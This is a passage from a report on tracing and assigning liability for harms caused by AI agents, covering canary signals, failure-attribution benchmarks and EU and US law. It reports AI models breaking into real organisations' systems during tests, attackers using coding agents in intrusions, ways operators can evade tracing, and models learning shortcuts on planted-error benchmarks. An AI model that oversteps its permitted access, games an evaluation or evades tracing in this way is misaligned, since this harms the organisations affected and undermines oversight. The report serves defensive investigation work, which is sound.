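The same files helped to identify the intruder. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he had asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. Anthropic would have received the same text, but as a routine request for help with a job application. It became evidence only when the researchers saw it in the same directory as the attacks.

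The files included plans for making money from the stolen data, but nothing to confirm that the intruder had carried them out. An investigator would need records from banks, cryptocurrency exchanges or buyers to find out.

The investigation also intruded on the developer's privacy. The copied installation still contained months of the developer's own sessions, mostly harmless work such as website design. The researchers had to go through these sessions to establish when the intruder took over, so the innocent developer's work became part of the case file.

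The OALABS researchers built their own program to put the sessions in order. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) offers a similar tool for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It merges the agent's logs, session transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline, and compares the logs with the saved sessions for signs that somebody has deleted or altered either. This works if somebody has tampered with only one of them. Somebody with full control of the machine could change both, and then only an outside record, such as the model vendor's, would expose the tampering.

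In both cases, investigators got the fullest record because an intruder was careless. A more careful intruder would have kept the agents on a machine nobody else could reach, and the two vendors and the victims would have had only their separate logs.

### Cases that nobody noticed

Published cases cannot show how common such incidents are, because they include only incidents that someone discovered. Check Point Research found that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or a model vendor's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. Hugging Face later detected an intrusion itself, but it is a technology company with its own AI tools for sorting alerts. A town council or a small supplier would be less likely to do so.

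When only the vendor discovers an incident, others may be unable to check its account. Check Point Research recalls that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign using Claude Code, which it had detected only by monitoring its own service. The disclosure gave no technical details, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look up in their logs, and independent researchers disputed it. Anthropic's record may have been accurate, but nobody outside the company could compare it with another.

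The best evidence of how much goes unnoticed is Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic began reviewing the test transcripts on 23 July. By the end of the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems, and it notified those organisations on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the earliest incidents dated from April and that the two organisations Anthropic was able to contact had not detected anything.

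Anthropic had therefore held the relevant transcripts for about three months in the earliest cases, and it took two days to find the incidents once it looked. The affected organisations did not know that anything had happened, so they could hardly have asked it to look sooner. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures came close together, probably more because of when the companies checked their records than because of when their agents misbehaved.

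However, three incidents at one company are not enough to estimate how often such incidents happen. They occurred in security tests in which the models had instructions to break into systems, and most agents have no such instructions. They also provide little evidence about ordinary failures like the altered bank details in the purchasing example, where every company's system works normally and a customer may be the only person with a complaint. To estimate how often those failures occur, someone would have to choose a sample of agent tasks before knowing the outcomes, then obtain the records of every company that handled them.

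## Experiments on tracing actions to their source

OpenAI and Hugging Face learned from files the agents had left behind that they were investigating the same agents. Chocron and colleagues tested a way to deliberately link an agent's behaviour to the account that runs it. Other researchers have studied the later stage of finding which step in an agent's complete log caused a failure.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

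The affected side sees only an agent's behaviour, while the vendor sees only its model calls and account. The method connects the two through text that both sides usually hold, because an agent has to send its model what it has read to get its next action. If an investigator puts a recognisable signal in something the agent will read, the vendor should find that signal in the logs of a session linked to an account.

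Chocron and colleagues call these signals canaries. Their protocol has four steps.

1. An authorised party, such as a platform's abuse team, places the signals in content that the agent will read.
2. The authorised party notes when the agent reads the content.
3. It sends the signals, and a short time window around that moment, to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the investigators.

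The vendor checks only the sessions running during the time window, which keeps the search small. It also runs the search itself, so the investigators do not see other customers' text.

Suppose the supplier's agent in the purchasing example belonged to an impostor who used vendor B's model. An investigator takes over the firm's side of the conversation and asks about a further order under the reference KV-58213-QT. The impostor's agent passes the message to its model at 14:03. The investigator does not know which vendor the impostor uses, so each vendor receives the reference and a time window from 14:02 to 14:04. Vendor B finds the reference in one session and knows whose account it is. If the investigator had written through the firm's own purchasing agent, vendor A would also have found the reference in the firm's session, and somebody would have had to rule out that match.

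This version requires the investigator to be able to send the agent messages. Some agents, such as one that scans companies' servers for weaknesses, accept no messages. For these, the investigator has to predict where the agent will go next, leave signals there, and set up a trigger, such as a file that sends an alert when something reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal, and the search finds nothing rather than pointing to an innocent account.

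The agent must also still be running, so this method can't trace many frauds that victims notice late. In principle, a vendor that still had the logs could search them for distinctive text the agent had already read, such as the firm's original order. The experiments used only signals planted for tracing.

### Exact strings and meanings

The order reference is an exact-string signal. A filename or a case number would also work, as long as nobody else is likely to use it in the same few minutes. In the tests, a plain text search found every such code that reached the model in the conversations and the security challenges.

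Some codes never reach the model, even when the operator is not trying to avoid being traced. A voice agent may mishear a reference number, and a browsing agent may discard the hidden parts of a page or summarise the rest. In the web tests, codes in the visible text reached the model most often. The best-placed ones got through more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first condensed the page.

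A meaning-based signal can survive rewording because it does not depend on particular words. In a conversation, it might be a habit of conceding a point and then reversing it, or of giving very precise figures. On a web page, it might be what the page is for, such as a small local business or a hobby. The vendor cannot find such a signal with a text search, so it uses a classifier, a program trained to estimate whether a session contains the signal.

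Some innocent sessions have these properties too. Many people give precise figures, for example. The protocol therefore relies on combinations of properties. The investigator draws *k* properties at random from a longer list, keeps the choice secret from the operator, and plants all of them. The vendor reports a session only if it finds at least *m* of the *k* in it.

### The rule with invented numbers

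Assume that each property occurs by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary session has all five of five chosen properties is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. For at least eight of nine, the calculation adds the nine ways of having exactly eight to the one way of having all nine:

9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.000000082

That is about 0.008 false matches in 100,000 sessions. The last column below adds the assumption that the vendor detects each planted property 90% of the time.

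| Properties the vendor must find | False matches in 100,000 sessions | Chance of finding the right session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 99% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.008 | 77% |

Requiring eight of nine planted signals works better than requiring five of five in both columns. Planting more signals lets the vendor require more evidence while still allowing for a missed signal.

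### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based signals in three settings. In the first, they used 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each, written by a language model, with about 180,000 left unmarked for comparison. In the second, they used web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, with 10,000 pages for planting signals and about 200,000 left unmarked. In the third, they had an agent try to break into fifteen practice websites built for the experiment. They used half of this setting's 300 unmarked sessions to adjust the classifier and the other half to measure false matches.

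| Setting | Rule | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rates are far higher than those in the invented example, partly because real properties tend to occur together. In the security tests, the classifier reported an average of 6.3 of the 28 listed properties per unmarked session. If the properties had been independent and equally common, about 1% of unmarked sessions would have matched four of five, but the measured rate was more than three times that.

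Whether such rates are acceptable depends on how many sessions the vendor has active. If 10,000 were active in the window, the conversation rule would return about 150 unrelated sessions along with the correct one, and the web rule would return more than 1,000. A stricter conversation rule, six of nine, would cut the 150 to about 20, but it detected only 79% of the marked conversations. Requiring all five signals on web pages lowered the false-match rate to 2.0% and the detection rate to 86.3%.

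A meaning-based search therefore gives investigators a shortlist, and suspending every account on it would punish many innocent people. An investigator who can reach the agent again could presumably plant a different set of signals and keep only the accounts that match both times. Searching for exact strings largely avoids these false matches, because a random code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session.

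The results for web pages and security challenges may also somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find the properties in, and the researchers didn't run a comparison with equal lengths. In the security tests, they measured 150 sessions, so each false match changes the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. They also disclose that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for these tests after seeing how the alternatives performed.

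### Operators who resist tracing

An operator who wants to avoid being traced can alter incoming text before it reaches the vendor. Exact strings do not reliably survive such changes, so they are suited to tracing operators who are not trying to hide, such as a company whose misconfigured agent floods another firm's service with queries.

Meaning-based signals did better. General rewording weakened them only a little in the web and security tests, but more in the conversations. Operators who knew the whole list of possible properties weakened the method further, most of all in conversations, which are short and have few places for a signal. But heavy rewriting also removed details that the agent needed for its own task, and operators who discarded every suspicious session lost a large share of the ordinary ones too. Some operators would accept these losses, so the method makes evasion less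 attractive but does not prevent it.

### What a match depends on

The protocol cannot trace an operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines, because no vendor has a log to search. It also requires the vendor to keep the link between sessions and accounts, to retain what its classifier needs for at least the length of the search, and to answer honestly. Chocron and colleagues leave dishonest vendors outside their design, which is a real gap because in the Hugging Face intrusion the vendor was also the operator and would have been searching for itself.

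The matched account may belong to a victim, like the developer whose Claude installation an intruder had copied. It may also belong to a company that resells model access, which would have to search its own logs to identify the customer.

The tests included no real vendor's logs and no deployed agents. A language model wrote the conversations, and the researchers built the security challenges. The tests used real web pages with artificial signals on them. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of search is technically feasible. They are weaker evidence about how many false matches it would produce among a vendor's actual customers, because those customers' sessions differ from synthetic conversations in ways that nobody outside the vendor can measure.

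### Finding the step that caused the failure

Once investigators know the account, they may be able to obtain the agent's full log, but they still have to work out where things went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they test it by giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking which agent and which step caused the failure.

Where a failure is traced to depends on what counts as its cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later part of the system is supposed to catch a mistake, they attribute the failure to the step where that check fails. In the purchasing example, the false account number arrives at step 9. If the firm's agent was supposed to compare account numbers with those on file, the decisive step would be step 10, when vendor A's model writes the payment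 request without making the comparison. If no later part of the system was supposed to check, the decisive step would be step 9 or an earlier step at the supplier. The failure could therefore be attributed to either company from the same log, depending on a duty that may not be recorded there.

People who read the same log also disagree. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled their cases independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that it is often a mistake to ask which single step was at fault.

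### Scores with partial and complete logs

Research on tracing agent failures to their source grew quickly after the release of Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the first decisive error. One part covers teams of agents assembled by software, and the other covers a team designed by people. *Structural Baselines* reports that the first methods found the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part and 8.8% in the other.

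Scores for finding the step that caused a failure have risen a good deal. In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported a method that maps how steps influence one another. Run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the method found the step responsible in 55.2% of failures by software-assembled agent teams but only 29.3% of those by the human-designed team.

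The Who&When dataset records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the log. They built a test set of 220 failures by three agent systems, with complete inputs, outputs, tool logs and settings, and measured how much each part of the record helped.

| Test | What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
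|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-assembled teams | Outputs | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, human-designed team | Outputs | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | The complete log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The complete log, and re-running the agents | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The Who&When scores in the table come from the 2026 method, which was not given the task's correct answer, while the scores from Chen and colleagues come from tests in which the model was given it. Without the answer, accuracy with the complete log was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

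The firm in the purchasing example is in a worse position than the outputs-only rows suggest, since it would have only the supplier's final messages. Completing the record raised accuracy in identifying the step by about three quarters, but the model still misidentified it in roughly seven cases out of ten.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Microsoft's Magentic-One. The model found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early wrong assumption may cause no visible trouble until much later, when the log contains many other apparent errors.

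Newer models are not necessarily better at finding the decisive step. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) gave 218 of the same logs to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found the step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% in Chen and colleagues' test. The two results are not directly comparable because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of very long requests and used a different procedure.

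### What the log has to contain

Zhu and Pu also built 312 logs of their own to find out which fields matter. In 216 of them, one component picks the wrong record early in the task, but nothing looks wrong at first. Later the system looks up the mistaken reference, updates the wrong record successfully, and fails a final check. The case of the false bank details is similar, since the payment itself succeeds.

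With the complete log, the five models found the original mistake in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced each log to generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions, such as the component, the tool and whether the operation succeeded. The models could still tell almost perfectly that something had failed, but none found the original mistake in more than 0.5% of cases. In 99% of cases they blamed the later update, where the damage became visible.

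OpenTelemetry traces made with the default settings will resemble the reduced logs, but operators can switch on content recording, so using OpenTelemetry does not make the task impossible. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the decisions, accuracy again fell to zero for every model. Investigators therefore need a record of what each component chose, which a complete list of operations does not provide.

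In a further test, Zhu and Pu hid fields until pairs of logs with different causes looked identical, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient to identify the cause. Every model avoided naming a cause when very little was left in the log, but several named one when the log was still detailed.

| Model | Named a cause without sufficient evidence | After an instruction to rule out other causes first |
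|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol more timid. It declined to answer 34.0% of the cases that the evidence could decide, up from 24.3%.

These errors matter a great deal when several companies hold the records. If the firm, the email tool and the payment provider hand over detailed logs but the supplier refuses, the combined record will look thorough but lack the evidence needed to identify the culprit. A model may then blame one of the companies that cooperated. Anyone using a model for this work should have it list which missing records could change its answer.

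### Planted errors are easier to find than real ones

Collecting real failures and agreeing on their causes takes a long time, so newer benchmarks often create failures deliberately. The largest is *Who&When Pro*, with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took a successful run, introduced an error at one step, and kept the case only if the run then failed. This gives much stronger evidence of the cause than a reader's judgement of a failed run.

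However, planting errors can leave traces that make them easier to find. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads each step without seeing the others. In the 311 runs of one agent system, it found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found 58.8%. The planted errors had a recognisable wording. In this system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error in all but one run, so it was possible to locate the error without reading the text.

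Models trained on these cases learned the shortcut. They scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most nine points.

These findings make some high scores hard to interpret. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because current methods find nearly all the errors in them, and the shortcuts may partly explain that success. The findings are also a reason for caution about specialised tools in general. *AgenTracer* trained a small model, partly on planted faults, that beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%. Xu and Gao did not test this model, and Who&When contains no planted faults, so the model's advantage may well be genuine.

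Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes 108 planted errors with 55 failures that agents produced on their own. The simple classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier did better on the planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on the natural failures (54.5% to 20.0%). The natural failures are closer to what investigators would encounter in practice, but the two groups also differ in the kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap.

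The choice of score can also mislead. In the benchmark Aegis, several agents may be at fault, and the model has to name all of them. Simply naming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents at fault counted, naming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Naming every agent is useless for deciding who should answer for harm, so a buyer should ask for the exact-match score.

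### Causes outside the log

Most of these tests assume that the cause lies in the agents' own behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* uses a test set from agents that used 36 MCP servers and 220 tools. It started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent had not caused the failure. That is reasonable for a tool that helps developers fix agents, but someone investigating the valve purchase would be most interested in those 12 runs, where the fault may lie with a tool or its data.

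For cases where no log survives, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into the text as the agents write it, so that an investigator could tell which agent in a team wrote a passage. This would not show which customer's account was behind the agent unless somebody had recorded that link.

An investigator can also test a suspected cause by changing one step and running the agents again from there. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) requires this test before blaming an earlier event. In Chen and colleagues' tests, re-running raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault by three percentage points, but they had working copies of every system. The firm could re-run its own agent with the correct account number and see whether the payment went to the right place. It could not re-run the supplier's agent without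 the supplier's software, the same version of vendor B's model, and the supplier's data from the day of the order.

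## What the law requires and who is liable

The firm may never learn that vendor B exists unless someone makes the supplier open its records. A law can require companies to keep and share certain records before anything goes wrong, and a court can order a company to hand over what it has after a loss. Liability rules also matter because they determine how much a claimant has to prove, and therefore which records the claimant needs.

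### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires record-keeping only for systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products can also be high-risk. The agent that orders valves in the purchasing example would not normally count as high-risk, so these duties would probably not apply to it.

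An agent that screens job applicants would usually qualify. Suppose an employer buys one from a software company. The agent runs on an outside vendor's model and gets background checks from another company's agent. One check returns a stranger's criminal record, and the employer rejects the applicant. The act calls the software company the provider and the employer the deployer, its term for the operator.

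Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to finding risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the log must contain, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it does not specify which data to log, as appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* points out. The article does not require an identifier linking one company's log to another's.

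Article 19 then requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The table shows how they apply to the hiring agent.

| Company | Role under the act | Duty to keep logs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | The agent's logs under its control, for at least six months |
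| Employer | Deployer | The agent's logs under its control, for at least six months |
| Model vendor | Supplier of a model | None under these two articles |
| Background-check company | Supplier of a service | None under these two articles, unless its own agent is also high-risk |

If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the employer may control very few logs. The software company would have records of the background-check request and the false answer. The background-check company would have the record of the search that matched the wrong person. Neither the employer nor the software company has to keep records it does not control.

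The applicant also cannot use these articles to demand a log. The employer must report a serious incident to the software company and the authorities, and cooperate with any investigation. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, for documents the act requires. The authority can request them from the provider or the deployer. An equality body could therefore compare documents from both companies, but the article does not mention model vendors or tool companies.

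### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the act.

In the example, the software company needs such agreements with the model vendor and, if it built in the background checks, with the company that runs them. It could use the agreements to require a copy of the relevant logs after an incident. But the article does not mention logs, and the software company can meet its own duty to store logs without having anyone else's. Whether the agreements cover logs will depend on how much help the software company needs to investigate incidents and how well it negotiates.

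The position is less clear if the employer connected the background-check service to the agent itself, as MCP makes easy. The service is then "used" in a high-risk system, but the software company may not know about it and so could hardly sign an agreement with the service's owner. Many MCP servers are open source, and the article also exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, though not those who publish general-purpose models that way.

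The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, explicitly added AI models to Article 25(4) and made breaches of that provision subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It did not change the logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26.

The Digital AI Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

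A hiring agent already on the market before the December 2027 date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change. Makers update agents often, so an older agent's exemption will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

### Software as a product

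The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The AI Act does not specify who must compensate an injured person.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. The EU corrected the cutoff date in May because the original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. Member states have until 9 December to write the new directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Only about a third had published draft bills by June,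 according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The new directive expressly counts software as a product. DataGuidance cites a recital under which the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software if its makers develop or supply it without a commercial purpose.

Suppose a family buys a home agent that runs on a hosted model and reads forecasts from a weather service. During a frost it turns the heating off, a pipe bursts, and the repairs cost €20,000. The agent is a product. The model and the weather service are probably components, because the directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

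The agent's maker is liable for defects in the agent and in any component it integrated or let someone else integrate. The maker of a defective component is also liable. The family can therefore sue the agent's maker without knowing whether the model misread the forecast or the forecast was wrong, as long as it can show that the agent as a whole was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full €20,000 from any one of them, which protects the family if another is bankrupt or abroad. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. The agent's maker owes the family just as much if an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by planting an instruction in the forecast, but it can ask for a reduction if the family was partly at fault.

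The model vendor has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions the agent's maker gave. Evidence of this is unusually accessible because the maker's prompts pass through the vendor's model, so both companies can have copies.

The rules work less well if the family connected the weather service themselves. The agent's maker is liable for that component only if it authorised or consented to the connection. A court could decide that the maker consented by selling an agent that accepts any MCP server, or it could require the maker to have approved that particular service. If the maker did not consent, the family might have to show whether the agent or the weather service was defective.

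### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9 of the directive, once the family has sued and presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a trace of several thousand spans. A defendant can similarly ask for the claimant's evidence.

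The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after full disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that what it alleges is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

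This is a big change for claimants, but Article 9 applies only to the parties to a lawsuit. If the family sues only the agent's maker, the article does not give them access to the weather company's logs, though national procedure may. The article also covers only evidence at a party's disposal, so a company that keeps poor records has less to disclose. The presumption for complex cases may make up for this, but only if the family has enough other evidence to show that a defect is likely.

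The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is much shorter than the time an injured person has to sue. That person has three years from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. In most cases the right to sue expires ten years after the product came onto the market. The minimum for logs is six months, and it covers only high-risk systems. A maker might delete a log in the seventh month and receive a claim in the second year. The act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could find six months too short for some agents.

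Another rule helps injured people who do not know whom to sue. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, the injured person can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. This gives sellers a reason to know who made the agents they sell, but the rule does not require them to find out who operates an unknown agent that caused damage over the internet.

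The directive would not help the firm that lost its deposit, because the firm is a company and what it lost is money. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have set common EU rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so such claims now depend on each country's own law. Its disclosure rules would probably not have helped the firm either, because they covered only high-risk systems.

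### Negligence and autonomy in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these directives, so most claims over an agent's mistakes rest on state law. In a contract claim, the claimant must show that the other party broke a promise. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the damage. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract or other special relationship, which is a serious obstacle if the firm wants to sue vendor B.

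Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the supplier sued in California over a mistake by the purchasing agent, the firm could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, nor could Vendor A argue this about its model.

AB 316 makes it harder to argue that nobody is at fault, but it leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Vendor A could still argue that its model correctly copied an account number that was already false when it arrived. To decide whether that is true, the court would need vendor A's record of the call and the supplier's message.

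### May a platform insist on knowing that an agent is acting?

A platform can hardly keep a separate record of what an agent did if it does not know the agent is present. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the main American case on this point. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for a user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site behind a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon complained that the Assistant used customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not distinguish the Assistant's activity from a person's.

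Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

The decision depended on which computers communicate with each other. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity accesses it.

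Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable under the hacking law. Power Ventures had kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges said the earlier decision had assumed access without discussing it. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

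This narrow ruling concerned a temporary order. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other facts, for instance if it had more control over the Assistant, or whether it could be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which includes negligence. Amazon told Engadget that it was "evaluating our next steps" (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

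A platform can still demand disclosure by contract. The Ninth Circuit observed in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the customers who accept them, so Amazon could presumably close the account of a customer who used an undeclared agent. But it would first have to detect the agent. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string declaring the Assistant. Without that string, Amazon has to infer the Assistant's presence from behaviour.

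If the Assistant bought the wrong product, Amazon's log would show a purchase by a signed-in customer. Perplexity would have received the screenshots and sent the instructions, so it would have the best evidence of whether the agent or the person chose the product. The August ruling does not require Perplexity to keep that evidence or give it to Amazon.

### How contracts move the loss

Most companies in an agent's chain have a contract with at least one adjacent company, and those contracts often matter more than the general law. Three kinds of clause do the most to allocate liability. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise a particular result, such as correct output. A liability cap limits what the seller pays if it breaks the promises it did make. An indemnity obliges one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

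Suppose the firm's deposit was $50,000, and it paid a software company $1,000 a month for its purchasing agent and vendor A $500 a month. Both contracts cap liability at twelve months' fees. If a court found that both companies had broken their contracts, the firm could recover at most $12,000 from the software company and $6,000 from vendor A, so it would still bear at least $32,000 of the loss. If both contracts also excluded indirect losses, the firm would probably get nothing for the days when its factory stood idle without valves.

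An indemnity can also shift a loss to the operator. In Forrester's example of the support agent that compiled 200 customer records, some of those customers might sue the model vendor. If the operator had agreed to cover claims arising from its use of the model, it would have to pay the vendor's legal costs and any damages, even though the customers had not sued the operator.

An operator signs a contract with each of its suppliers, and their standard terms tend to leave the loss with the operator, which usually has little power to change them. There is a reasonable case for this, since the operator chooses the task, sets the spending limits and decides whether a person approves payments. A model vendor that charges a few cents for a call also cannot insure every payment its customers make. But the operator may not be able to inspect the model or an agent it bought, so it may have to pay for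 faults it had no means of finding.

A contract limits the rights only of those who agree to it. Even then, a manufacturer in the EU cannot use one to exclude its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. The family with the burst pipe could claim the full €20,000 even if the licence it accepted capped liability at €100. Contracts have more effect between companies. The directive lets a product's maker agree not to recover compensation from a small company that supplied defective software, in which case the maker bears the whole loss.

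Contracts can also secure evidence that the law does not provide. The firm could require the supplier to name the companies behind its agent, keep logs for three years, and return a trace with each order. The firm may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms with an order for forty valves, but a car manufacturer that buys a million parts probably does.

### Whom the firm could sue

The table lists the firm's options for dealing with the misdirected deposit, assuming, as in the example, that the false account number came from the supplier's agent.

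| Possible defendant | Likely ground | What the firm would have to show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | Fraud | Who controls the account that received the money | The receiving bank |
| The supplier | Contract | That the supplier's agent sent the false number | The firm and the supplier |
| The supplier | Negligence | That poor security or a careless setup let the number change | The supplier, perhaps vendor B |
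| The maker of the firm's agent | Contract | That the agent lacked a check its maker had promised | The firm and the maker |
| Vendor A | Contract | That its model broke a promise, for example to follow instructions | The firm and vendor A |
| Vendor B | Negligence | That B owed the firm a duty, and that its model changed a correct number | Vendor B and the supplier |
| The payment provider | Contract or payment law | That it departed from the order or ignored a warning it had to act on | The payment provider and the bank |

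The fraudster is the most obviously liable party but usually the hardest to find. The payment provider has a strong defence because it carried out a genuine order from its customer's account. In the United States, bank transfer rules also generally let the receiving bank rely on the account number, even if the name on the order belongs to somebody else, unless the bank knows the two don't match.

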